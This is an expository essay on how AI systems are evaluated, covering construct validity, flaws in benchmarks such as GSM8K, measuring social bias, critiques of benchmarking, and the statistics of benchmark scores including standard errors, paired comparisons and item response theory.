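# Validity and agreed protocols for evaluating AI systems' reliability and bias

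## What it means to evaluate an AI system, and what makes a test valid

Evaluating an AI system means using a planned procedure to find out how it behaves or how well it performs. Developers do this while they build a system and again before they release it, and buyers, regulators and outside researchers do it afterwards. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce new text, and can answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation. Some of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. An older line of work deals with software that ranks or sorts people, for example by how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

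Evaluators usually test an AI system with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks (each called an item) with a rule for scoring the answers. People use the score to support a much broader claim, such as that a model reasons well or treats men and women fairly, but they can't observe those properties directly in the answers. Psychologists have had the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety for about a century. They call such a property a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct.

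### One benchmark, taken apart

GSM8K, one of the plainest benchmarks, is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In a typical problem, given in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must work out how many she sold altogether (half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72). Problems take between two and eight such steps. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all, but the models of 2021 could not. By early 2025 the leading models scored around 95%, and many researchers regarded the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to separate them. Researchers still use it, and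 *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes experiments on 1,000 of its items.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which checks whether the model's final number equals the one in the answer key. Problems can arise in each of these three parts.

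Cobbe and colleagues offered the GSM8K problems as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability", but they also wrote that much of the difficulty lies in interpreting the question. A wrong answer may therefore come from misreading, faulty reasoning or an arithmetic error. Their own models made so many arithmetic errors that they added a calculator, which took over whenever a model wrote out a calculation in a certain notation. Models with and without a calculator are taking different tests, and Bean and colleagues would have dealt with this difference within the benchmark itself. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they worry about readers treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

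The task can fail because items are faulty. Contractors wrote the GSM8K problems and other contractors solved them. From how often the answers agreed, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained serious errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 of these problems to several leading models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. One problem has ten stalls of cows in its first sentence and twenty in its second, so it has no right answer. In their summary, they give the share of faulty items as 5%, but they removed 26 of the 300 problems and corrected the answer key for another, which makes 9%.

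A sound test item can also reveal little about a model's ability if the item or its answer was in the training data, a problem called contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning 1,205 new problems from human writers in the style of GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem from a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the new problems were hard to distinguish from the originals. Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on the new set, and the gap tended to be wider for models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems. Contamination had inflated some scores, but the leading models of the day showed little or no gap, and even the worst affected models could solve many problems that were not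 in their training data.

Exact-match grading can mark correct answers wrong. The scoring program usually takes the last number in the model's response and compares it with the key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found a grader that accepted an answer of 7 dollars but rejected 7.00 dollars. "15.0" did not match "15", and sometimes the last number in a response restated a condition from the question. They had the first 100 items checked as a public leaderboard graded them, and about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before a revision of the benchmark and second from the top after it. The effect depends on the models and the grader, and it can be much smaller. When Zhang and colleagues extracted badly formatted answers by hand for some of their models, their main findings hardly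 changed. With exact match, a model also sometimes gets full credit for reaching the right number by faulty reasoning.

Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the construct affects the score. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as a fussy grader does. Irrelevant easiness raises them, and Messick's example is a reading test whose passage some test-takers already know well. Contamination raises a language model's score in the same way, because the model has already seen test material in training.

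### Forms of validity

Evidence for construct validity comes in several forms. The definitions below follow Bean and colleagues, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019). The examples are illustrations.

| Form | What it requires | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test and its scores look plausible. | A ranking that puts a ten-year-old chatbot above every current model looks wrong before anyone knows why. |
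| Content | The items cover all important aspects of the construct. | A test of "mathematical reasoning" without geometry or proofs leaves out much of mathematics. |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other sound measures of the same construct. | Models that do well on GSM8K also do well on newly written problems of the same kind. |
| Discriminant | Scores do not track a different construct. | A reasoning score fails here if it rises when a model merely formats its numbers as the grader expects. |
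| Predictive | Scores forecast relevant results outside the test. | A coding score tells a company how many of a model's changes its engineers will accept. |
| Ecological | Test conditions resemble real use. | A customer-service model faces misspelt, half-finished messages from real customers. |
| Hypothesis | Scores bear out well-founded expectations about the construct. | If a test measures multi-step reasoning, models should fail more often on eight-step problems than on two-step ones. |
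| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects. | A hospital that selects patients by a software score checks who goes without care as a result. |

Criterion validity is how well a test's results agree with an outcome the tester already accepts as a standard. External validity is how well results under test conditions carry over to the real world, so it overlaps with predictive and ecological validity. None of these forms of validity is simply passed or failed. Jacobs and Wallach argue that construct validity is always a matter of degree, and theorists still disagree about what ultimately grounds it.

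### Two senses of reliability, two senses of bias

Engineers and psychologists use "reliability" to mean different things. System reliability is how consistently and predictably an AI system performs as required under stated conditions. Vendrow and colleagues use a strict version, in which a model is reliable at a kind of task if it always, or nearly always, answers clear questions of that kind correctly. Measurement reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or a different person scores it. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the difference probably came from the model.

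A measurement can be reliable even when the system being measured is not. If a model answers a certain question correctly on half its attempts, and a second laboratory finds the same rate a month later, the measurement is very reliable, but the model is still unreliable at answering that question.

Bias also has two meanings. Social bias consists of unjustified differences in how a system treats or describes groups of people. Statistical bias is a systematic error that pushes an estimate away from the true value, and it need not involve people. For example, a grader that rejects "7.00 dollars" underestimates the arithmetic ability of every model that writes prices that way. Statistical bias can also distort comparisons between social groups. Jacobs and Wallach note from earlier research that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more,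 so those figures would exaggerate the average height difference between the sexes.

A bathroom scale shows why repeating a measurement is not enough. Suppose it reads two kilograms too heavy. A person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it three mornings running and sees 72.0, 71.9 and 72.1. Each reading is the sum of three parts,

*xₙ = t + b + eₙ*,

where *t* is the true weight, *b* the fixed error of two kilograms, and *eₙ* a small random error that changes from one weighing to the next. If the random errors are independent and average out to zero, then taking the mean of *N* readings shrinks their spread in proportion to 1/√*N*. It does nothing to *b*. After a thousand weighings the person can be very confident of weighing 72 kilograms, and will still be wrong.

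Random error is thus a problem of reliability, and systematic error is a problem of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to model graders, the language models that many evaluators now use to score other models' answers. A model grader could consistently give the same wrong verdict. Detecting *b* takes a second instrument, preferably one that works on a different principle, because more weighings on the same scale will never reveal it.

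### From psychology to machine learning

The idea of construct validity came out of a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Until then, the familiar way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with a criterion, an outcome the tester cared about. For example, an employer cares how well a worker manipulates blocks only if the block test predicts something useful. But many psychological traits have no such outcome to check against.

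*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if X is only used to predict sweating. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has to be tested against other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, which supports the anxiety interpretation, and hardly at all with vocational aims, which counts against ambition. Confidence in an interpretation grows as the alternatives are ruled out. The paper compares this process to the history of the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, and later came to trust the readings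 more than that sense.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives a procedure for checking a test against other instruments. It defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Researchers measure several traits by several methods each and put all the correlations in one table. Different measures of one trait should agree with each other more than they agree with measures of other traits. A well-known test of "social intelligence" failed this check because three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and on the whole correlated more strongly with parts of a test of mental alertness.

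The demand for different methods matters in practice. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and which counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but that agreement would be poor evidence of validity, because the tools are all wrong in the same way about people whom the police arrest wrongly or never catch.

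By the late 1980s psychologists distinguished several kinds of validity. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that there is only one, construct validity, and that the others supply evidence for it. His 1989 definition made validity a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. Validity therefore applies to claims based on a GSM8K score, not to the benchmark itself. The same score may strongly support a claim about grade-school arithmetic but give hardly any support to one about scientific reasoning. Shepard (2016) reports that the joint testing standards of the American educational and psychological associations now define validity similarly, with reference to "proposed uses of tests".

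Machine learning took up these ideas late. Jacobs and Wallach applied them to fairness in computer systems in a paper that first circulated in 2019 and appeared at a conference in 2021. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) applied them to ImageNet, which tests recognition of objects in photographs, and GLUE, which tests language tasks. Researchers had come to treat these benchmarks as measures of vision or language understanding in general. The paper's title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover tours a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper argues that a finite collection of convenient tasks cannot represent a general ability, just as the museum cannot represent the world. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks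 against similar criteria and found at least one weakness in nearly all of them.

### Benchmarks, protocols, standards and audits

A benchmark fixes the items and the scoring rule. The protocol is the full written procedure that settles the rest, such as how the prompt is worded, how many attempts the model gets, and how long its answers may be. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, put five worked examples before every question and raised the maximum answer length from 256 tokens (word fragments) to 1,000, because some models were reaching the limit before they had finished their reasoning. Scores from the same benchmark under different protocols may not be comparable.

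A standard is a document of requirements or guidance that a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, has adopted. Much useful guidance falls outside this definition, including the detailed advice on protocols in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which nine countries and the European Union developed together. *Best Practice* warns that people use the word "evaluation" differently. Some use it for a single set of test items, while others call that a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity.

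An audit examines a particular system, often one already in use, against a particular question or requirement. Jacobs and Wallach describe an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that US health providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs and treated high cost as a sign of high need. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, so the predictions understated how ill they were. The auditors found this by comparing the predictions with patients' actual health, which the software had not used.

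That software might well have passed a test of how accurately it forecast costs. Similarly, a score of 95% on GSM8K cannot show that a model does simple arithmetic reliably unless we know how many of its lost marks come from bad questions and how many from its own mistakes. In both cases, someone could have a good test result and still lack good grounds for the claim they wanted to make. What would justify concluding from a test that an AI system is reliable or unbiased?

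## Theory: what must be shown before a score supports a claim

Anyone who concludes from a test that an AI system is reliable or unbiased relies on some idea of what makes a test valid. The three main theories of validity differ on what a construct such as reasoning is, and so on what evidence test makers must give the people who use the scores.

### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl held that to say what anxiety is, a psychologist has to state the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect anxiety with things anyone can observe, such as sweating palms, and others connect it with other constructs. Together the laws form a nomological network, and the construct gets its meaning from its place in that network. People who accept different networks can't agree on whether a test is valid. If one researcher counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another also counts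 repressed hostility, a test that picks up repressed hostility will look valid only to the second.

The argument-based account starts from Messick's view that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. The measurement theorist Michael Kane sets out the reasoning from score to decision as a series of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, a school might buy a mathematics tutor because the underlying model did well on GSM8K. The school would be assuming that the grader marked the answers correctly, that the model would do as well on other word problems, that it can explain problems as well as solve them, and that pupils will learn from the explanations. Even strong evidence that the grading was correct would not show that pupils will learn.

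*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity causally. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, a bathroom scale that reads too heavy is a valid but inaccurate measure of weight. A test of something that doesn't exist can't be valid, even if its scores correlate well with other things.

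### Which account suits language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) defends the nomological account for language models. He objects to the causal account because it's unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving like someone who reasons. Researchers studying models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. A defender of the causal account could reply that people should then stop attributing capabilities to models. Freiesleben finds this too strict, because attributing capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. He thinks the argument-based account does too little to clarify what "reasoning" means, and he notes that Kane himself expected claims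 about theoretical constructs to need a nomological network.

Under his proposal, researchers write down the network before they build any benchmark. For reasoning, he starts from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human mental abilities in which narrow tasks make up broader capabilities. The researchers then build a benchmark for each task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and combine the results into a weighted average for reasoning. Next, they run the whole set on many models and check the correlations. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores.

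Results that don't fit the theory are hard to interpret. Some studies, for example, suggest that language models do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either a benchmark is faulty or the theory of human minds doesn't describe these models, and the correlations alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. He chose a human theory so that "reasoning" would keep its ordinary meaning. If researchers keep adjusting the network to fit language models, the word will drift from that meaning, and readers may not notice.

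Borsboom and colleagues doubted that many psychological terms could be defined by their relations to other things. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks of relations are thin because they can rarely give the same people dozens of tests, whereas an AI model can take any number. That removes one obstacle, but Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers ever tested their measures against a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular ones are. Being able to test models easily won't help unless researchers specify a network precisely enough for the results to contradict it.

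### From an idea to a number

Much of the trouble with bias benchmarks starts earlier, with the definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a social-science framework that separates four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The same levels might apply to stereotyping as follows.

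The background concept is everything that people mean by stereotyping. Some people count only false generalisations, and others count true ones too. People also disagree about whether to count flattering generalisations, or a story with a female nurse in it.

The systematised concept is one explicit definition tied to observable things. An evaluator might consider only women and people over 40, and define stereotyping as attributing a trait, skill or role to people because of their group, whether or not the generalisation is true. She then lists the patterns to look for, which Wallach and colleagues call indicators. One could be any sentence that attributes a trait to the whole group, such as "older workers can't learn new software". Stories about nurses need an indicator that is a rate over many outputs, because one story about a female nurse shows nothing, while a thousand stories without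 a male nurse would show a good deal. The evaluator then has to decide whether and how to combine that rate with the sentence counts.

The instrument is the procedure for finding these patterns, which consists of the annotators, their written guidelines and the rule for combining their answers. The annotators could be sociolinguists, who are good at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups, who have experience that others lack, or crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. The measurements are the numbers that result when the annotators apply the procedure to a sample of the system's outputs, for example 14 sweeping generalisations per 1,000 job references. That rate doesn't measure how the system writes other kinds of text, such as bedtime stories.

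A low score may mean that the system rarely stereotypes, that the definition is too narrow, or that the annotators missed things. Keeping the levels apart makes it easier to find out which. It also lets more people join the argument, because people who don't understand machine learning can still see that this definition leaves out disabled people, and so misses the habit of calling them "inspirational". StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, were built almost directly from a loose definition, and crowdworkers had to decide for themselves such things as whether a true generalisation is a stereotype. The benchmarks' scores may therefore mix several constructs under one name.

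The framework doesn't specify which definition is right or when a measurement is valid enough. Wallach and colleagues admit that the second question has no definitive answer, and they ask for stronger evidence when more depends on the result.

### Sound steps, unsound chain

Even a well-defined measurement is usually several steps away from the decision it is supposed to support. Different people often study different steps, and someone else puts the results together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that every step can be well supported while the whole chain is not. In symbols,

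*Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)*,

where *Warr(C)* means that the evidence for inference *C* is good enough for its intended use, and *C₂ ∘ C₁* means drawing *C₁* and then *C₂*.

The findings behind a claim can all be true and still not support it. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers at a firm catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. These findings don't show that the finished memos are sound, because neither measures whether the application finds the relevant cases. If it overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the draft, a fifth of the memos will be seriously defective.

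Reynolds wants evaluators to describe each study by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Here, comparing the two descriptions shows that the benchmark did not test searching and that the lawyers did not look for missing cases.

A chain can also fail when the descriptions match. Suppose system A scores higher than system B on a benchmark and, as expected, drafts fewer defective memos (10 in 100, against 40 in 100 for B). Reviewers catch 45 of these 50 defective memos, or 90%. If that rate held for each system, 1 memo in 100 from A and 4 from B would still be defective after review. But suppose reviewers catch all of B's defects, which are invented citations, and only half of A's, which are mostly omissions. Then A, despite its higher benchmark score, ends up with 5 defective memos in 100 and B with none.

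The mathematics shows what went wrong. Let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the memo after review. Then

*P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B)*,

summing over the possible states of the draft. The review study gives only *P(Z | D)*, the chance of each final result for a given kind of draft, averaged over systems. Using it in place of *P(Z | D, B)* is safe if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score carries no further information about how review will go. In the example it does.

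Reynolds's numbers for the law firm are invented, but some sellers of legal software have similarly reasoned from a component to the finished product without testing the product. They advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because the tools searched trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools it tested.

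He concedes that Kane's account already allows for all this, since a complete argument would include the assumptions that connect its steps. He adds a way to check these connections when the studies come from different places. A firm can also skip the benchmark and test its own finished work. In another of his invented examples, 1 of 200 reviewed memos on termination clauses has defects, and the statistical upper bound on the defect rate, 2.35%, is within the firm's limit of 3%. With the same application and the same review, 18 of 200 memos on reasonable notice have defects. The firm would have good grounds to use the application only for termination clauses, without settling whether the model can reason about law.

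### Whether good prediction is enough

That last possibility raises the old objection that a buyer does not need a theory of the construct if the score predicts what the buyer cares about. The psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote that claiming a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation".

Cronbach and Meehl accepted this for a test that only has to predict sweating palms. But a counsellor often has to forecast how someone will behave in a situation that nobody has studied. She has no correlation to look up, so she has to reason from what psychologists know about anxiety in general. A company that replaces its model or takes on a new kind of customer is in a similar position.

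More data of the same kind may not help an evaluator choose between two explanations of a score. Reynolds illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if emeralds are green, the next one examined after that date will be green, and if they are grue, it will be blue. In the same way, a model's success on a legal benchmark fits both "it can reason about law" and "it recognises questions from familiar sources". Success on another thousand questions from those sources would fit both descriptions equally well. To choose between them, an evaluator needs some idea of what produces the right answers, and then a test in which the two descriptions predict different results.

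The outcome used to check a score may need checking as well. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because it agreed with teachers' judgements of their pupils, but psychologists later came to trust the scale over the teachers. The problem was worse in US hospitals that chose patients by predicted cost, because cost was a poor stand-in for illness. For social bias, a company might use complaints from users, but people who expect nobody to listen may not complain. The objection therefore holds when the outcome is exactly what the user cares about and conditions stay much the same, but not for broad claims about reasoning or fairness.

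### Who decides what gets measured

Choosing the outcome also gives someone power. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that poor method is only part of what's wrong with benchmarks. They find in benchmarking four of the five "faces" of oppression described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. They argue that it is exploitative because researchers everywhere work to raise scores while rich companies collect most of the gains. It marginalises people who lack computing power or who work on languages that popular benchmarks ignore. It leaves many others in what Young called powerlessness, because they take part without any say over the terms. It also involves what she called cultural imperialism, because a standard that suits one culture passes for a neutral one. Branford and Kraft believe most people in the field mean well, but they call the injustice avoidable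 because the most powerful laboratories could change the system and haven't.

Some of their evidence is strong. An earlier analysis that Kraft co-wrote found that several of 20 question-answering benchmarks over-represented men and Western places. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, but the funding stayed secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's high score on the benchmark. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The secrecy and the lack of a written promise gave outsiders good reason to distrust the score, though they don't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

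A flawed or self-serving test can still detect a real ability, as GSM8K did in the leading models of its day. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public about how human-like AI is and exclude outsiders from the discussion.

Defenders of measurement can also point out that the critics found the Western slant by counting, and that shared tests let outsiders check what companies say about their own products. Better measures can represent a wider range of views, too. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares the spread of a model's answers to World Values Survey questions with the answers of people in different countries, so no single country's view has to be treated as correct.

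These replies don't fully answer the charge of powerlessness, because under the framework of Wallach and colleagues, a community can object to a definition of stereotyping and the company that runs the test can still ignore the objection. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs shared standards and welcome more rigorous methods. They want regulators to provide places where affected people can contest evaluations, and they want those evaluations to be specific to a use and repeated over time.

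### The call for an evaluation science

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make several of the same demands in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. They write that a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, and findings that hold beyond the original test. A science also improves its instruments over time, whereas AI researchers tend to build a benchmark, exhaust it within months and build another.

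They first ask that evaluations track performance in real use. Drug companies test a medicine before it goes on sale, and doctors and patients report side effects afterwards. Such reports helped US health officials discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and change the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17. By contrast, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

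Evaluators should then revise their tests based on what they learn from real use. Car safety campaigns first focused on bad drivers, then on whether cars protected their occupants, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists as well. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues imagine a company that finds the code its model writes works but users misunderstand it, so the company adds a test of how easy the code is to read.

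All of this needs institutions with money and authority. Researchers could once run a typical language benchmark on a laptop in a few hours. A single run of the large test suite in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* on 30 models required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

The comparison with medicine has its limits, as Weidinger and colleagues recognise. A drug company names the disease its product treats, while developers build general-purpose AI for uses they can't list in advance. Evaluators can't test every use, so they have to prioritise some concerns over others. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting where mistakes do the most harm, in fields such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the systems that affect the most vulnerable people.

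## Statistical analysis: how certain a benchmark score is

Even a well-designed test's score depends partly on luck, because the evaluator could have chosen other items and a language model may give different answers to the same question. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves a score. A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the score to two above it, and intervals built this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed report neither.

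### These items, or items like them

An evaluator first has to decide which kind of accuracy to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the specific items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential items similar to them.

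Suppose a model answers each of *n* items *K* times. Let *xᵢ* be its chance of getting item *i* right, and *σᵢ²* the variance of a single answer to that item, which is *xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)* when answers are simply right or wrong. Under the formulas in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the squared standard error for generalized accuracy is

*SE² = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n*.

The term *Var(x)* accounts for the possibility that another set of items might have been easier or harder. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so this term drops out, leaving *E[σ²]/(nK)*.

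If a model scores 80% on 200 items and always gets the same 160 right, its benchmark accuracy has a standard error of zero, but its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points. A single run can't distinguish this model from one that always gets the same 100 items right and has a 60% chance on each of the others. For the second model, the standard errors after one run are 2.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.8 for generalized accuracy. After ten runs they are 0.8 and 1.6. Further runs would bring the first close to zero, but the second can't fall below 1.4 with only 200 items.

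Treating the 2,000 answers from ten runs as 2,000 separate items would give a standard error of 0.9 points, little more than half the correct figure for generalized accuracy. The same mistake is easy to make when items come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several of its questions. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error in Miller's data, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates 250 grade-school mathematics problems into ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

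Accuracy on a benchmark is enough when only the benchmark's own items matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. But most people read a benchmark score as evidence of a wider ability, so the uncertainty estimate must also account for the choice of items. Wang faults the makers of Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their confidence intervals only on differences between runs.

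Some evaluators try to remove those differences by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against it. In one of his examples, a model's expected score on a true/false test rises from 67% at the normal setting to 75% at zero, because the model always gets right the items it was previously more likely than not to get right. Lowering the temperature also may not reduce the overall uncertainty. On CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, Wang found about the same total noise at a low temperature as at a high one, with more of it coming from the items and less from the answers.

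The formulas also don't account for the wording of the prompt or the choice of grader. Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A gets 160 of 200 items right and model B gets 168, a gap of 4 points. An analyst who treats these as independent samples finds standard errors of 2.83 and 2.59 points. The standard error of the gap is then

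*√(2.83² + 2.59²) = 3.84 points*,

and the gap is about 1.0 standard error, far short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally ask for. But both models answered the same items, and the analyst can use that.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 154 | 6 |
| **A wrong** | 14 | 26 |

The models differ on only 20 of the 200 items. Each item scores +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The mean is 8/200, or 0.04, as before. The variance is 20/200 − 0.04² = 0.0984, so the standard error is √(0.0984/200) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The same gap is now about 1.8 standard errors. B is probably better, but the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to +8.3 points, which includes zero, so the result isn't conclusive.

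Pairing helps because models tend to find the same items hard. In symbols,

*Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)*,

and the covariance is large when they succeed and fail together. This invented pair is more alike than most. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of real models and found that the paired variance is usually about as large as the variance of one model's own marks. By that rule, A and B would disagree on about 32 items, and a split of 20 to 12 would put the gap at only 1.4 standard errors.

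Pairing works best when combined with repeated answers. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model scoring around 50% needs an 11-point lead to be significantly better in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing or averaging over many answers to each problem cuts that to 8 points, and doing both cuts it to between 2 and 4.

An evaluator can also work backwards to the number of items she needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *δ*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, she needs

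*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²*,

where *V* is the variance of the item-by-item differences. For the 4-point gap between A and B, that comes to about 480 items. Miller works through a 3-point gap with a variance of 1/9, gets 969, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

Many tests that companies write for their own products are far smaller, and the usual methods can be unreliable at that size. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tried eight prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to see what a small test would have concluded. Choosing the prompt with the highest score meant choosing a worse one 43% of the time. Bootstrapping, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by redrawing items from the sample, was also unreliable. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and even after a correction for making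 so many comparisons, at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. The more cautious Bonett-Price interval cut that to 0.6%, but with 20 tickets it could hardly ever tell any prompts apart. With 80 tickets, it ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time.

### Separating ability from difficulty

An average score also mixes up how able a model is with how hard the items are. *AI Measurement Science*, a text from Stanford University, points to item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate the two. Its simplest version gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each item *j* a difficulty *bⱼ*. If *pᵢⱼ* is the chance that the model gets the item right, then

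*log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = θᵢ − bⱼ*.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. The chance of a right answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A model of ability 1 would therefore score 73% on a test whose items all have difficulty 0, and 27% if they all have difficulty 2. Richer versions also estimate how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones and how often a guess succeeds. *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (2025) applies these versions to AI benchmarks.

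A generalized linear mixed model builds on this equation. It is "linear" because it adds and subtracts effects, and "generalized" because the sum gives the log-odds rather than the score itself. It is "mixed" because it can treat abilities as fixed numbers to estimate and difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. That distribution represents the population of similar items, so generalized accuracy is the average of *pᵢⱼ* over it. Suppose difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly, but its generalized accuracy is only about 78%, because hard items lower its chance of success more than easy items raise it.

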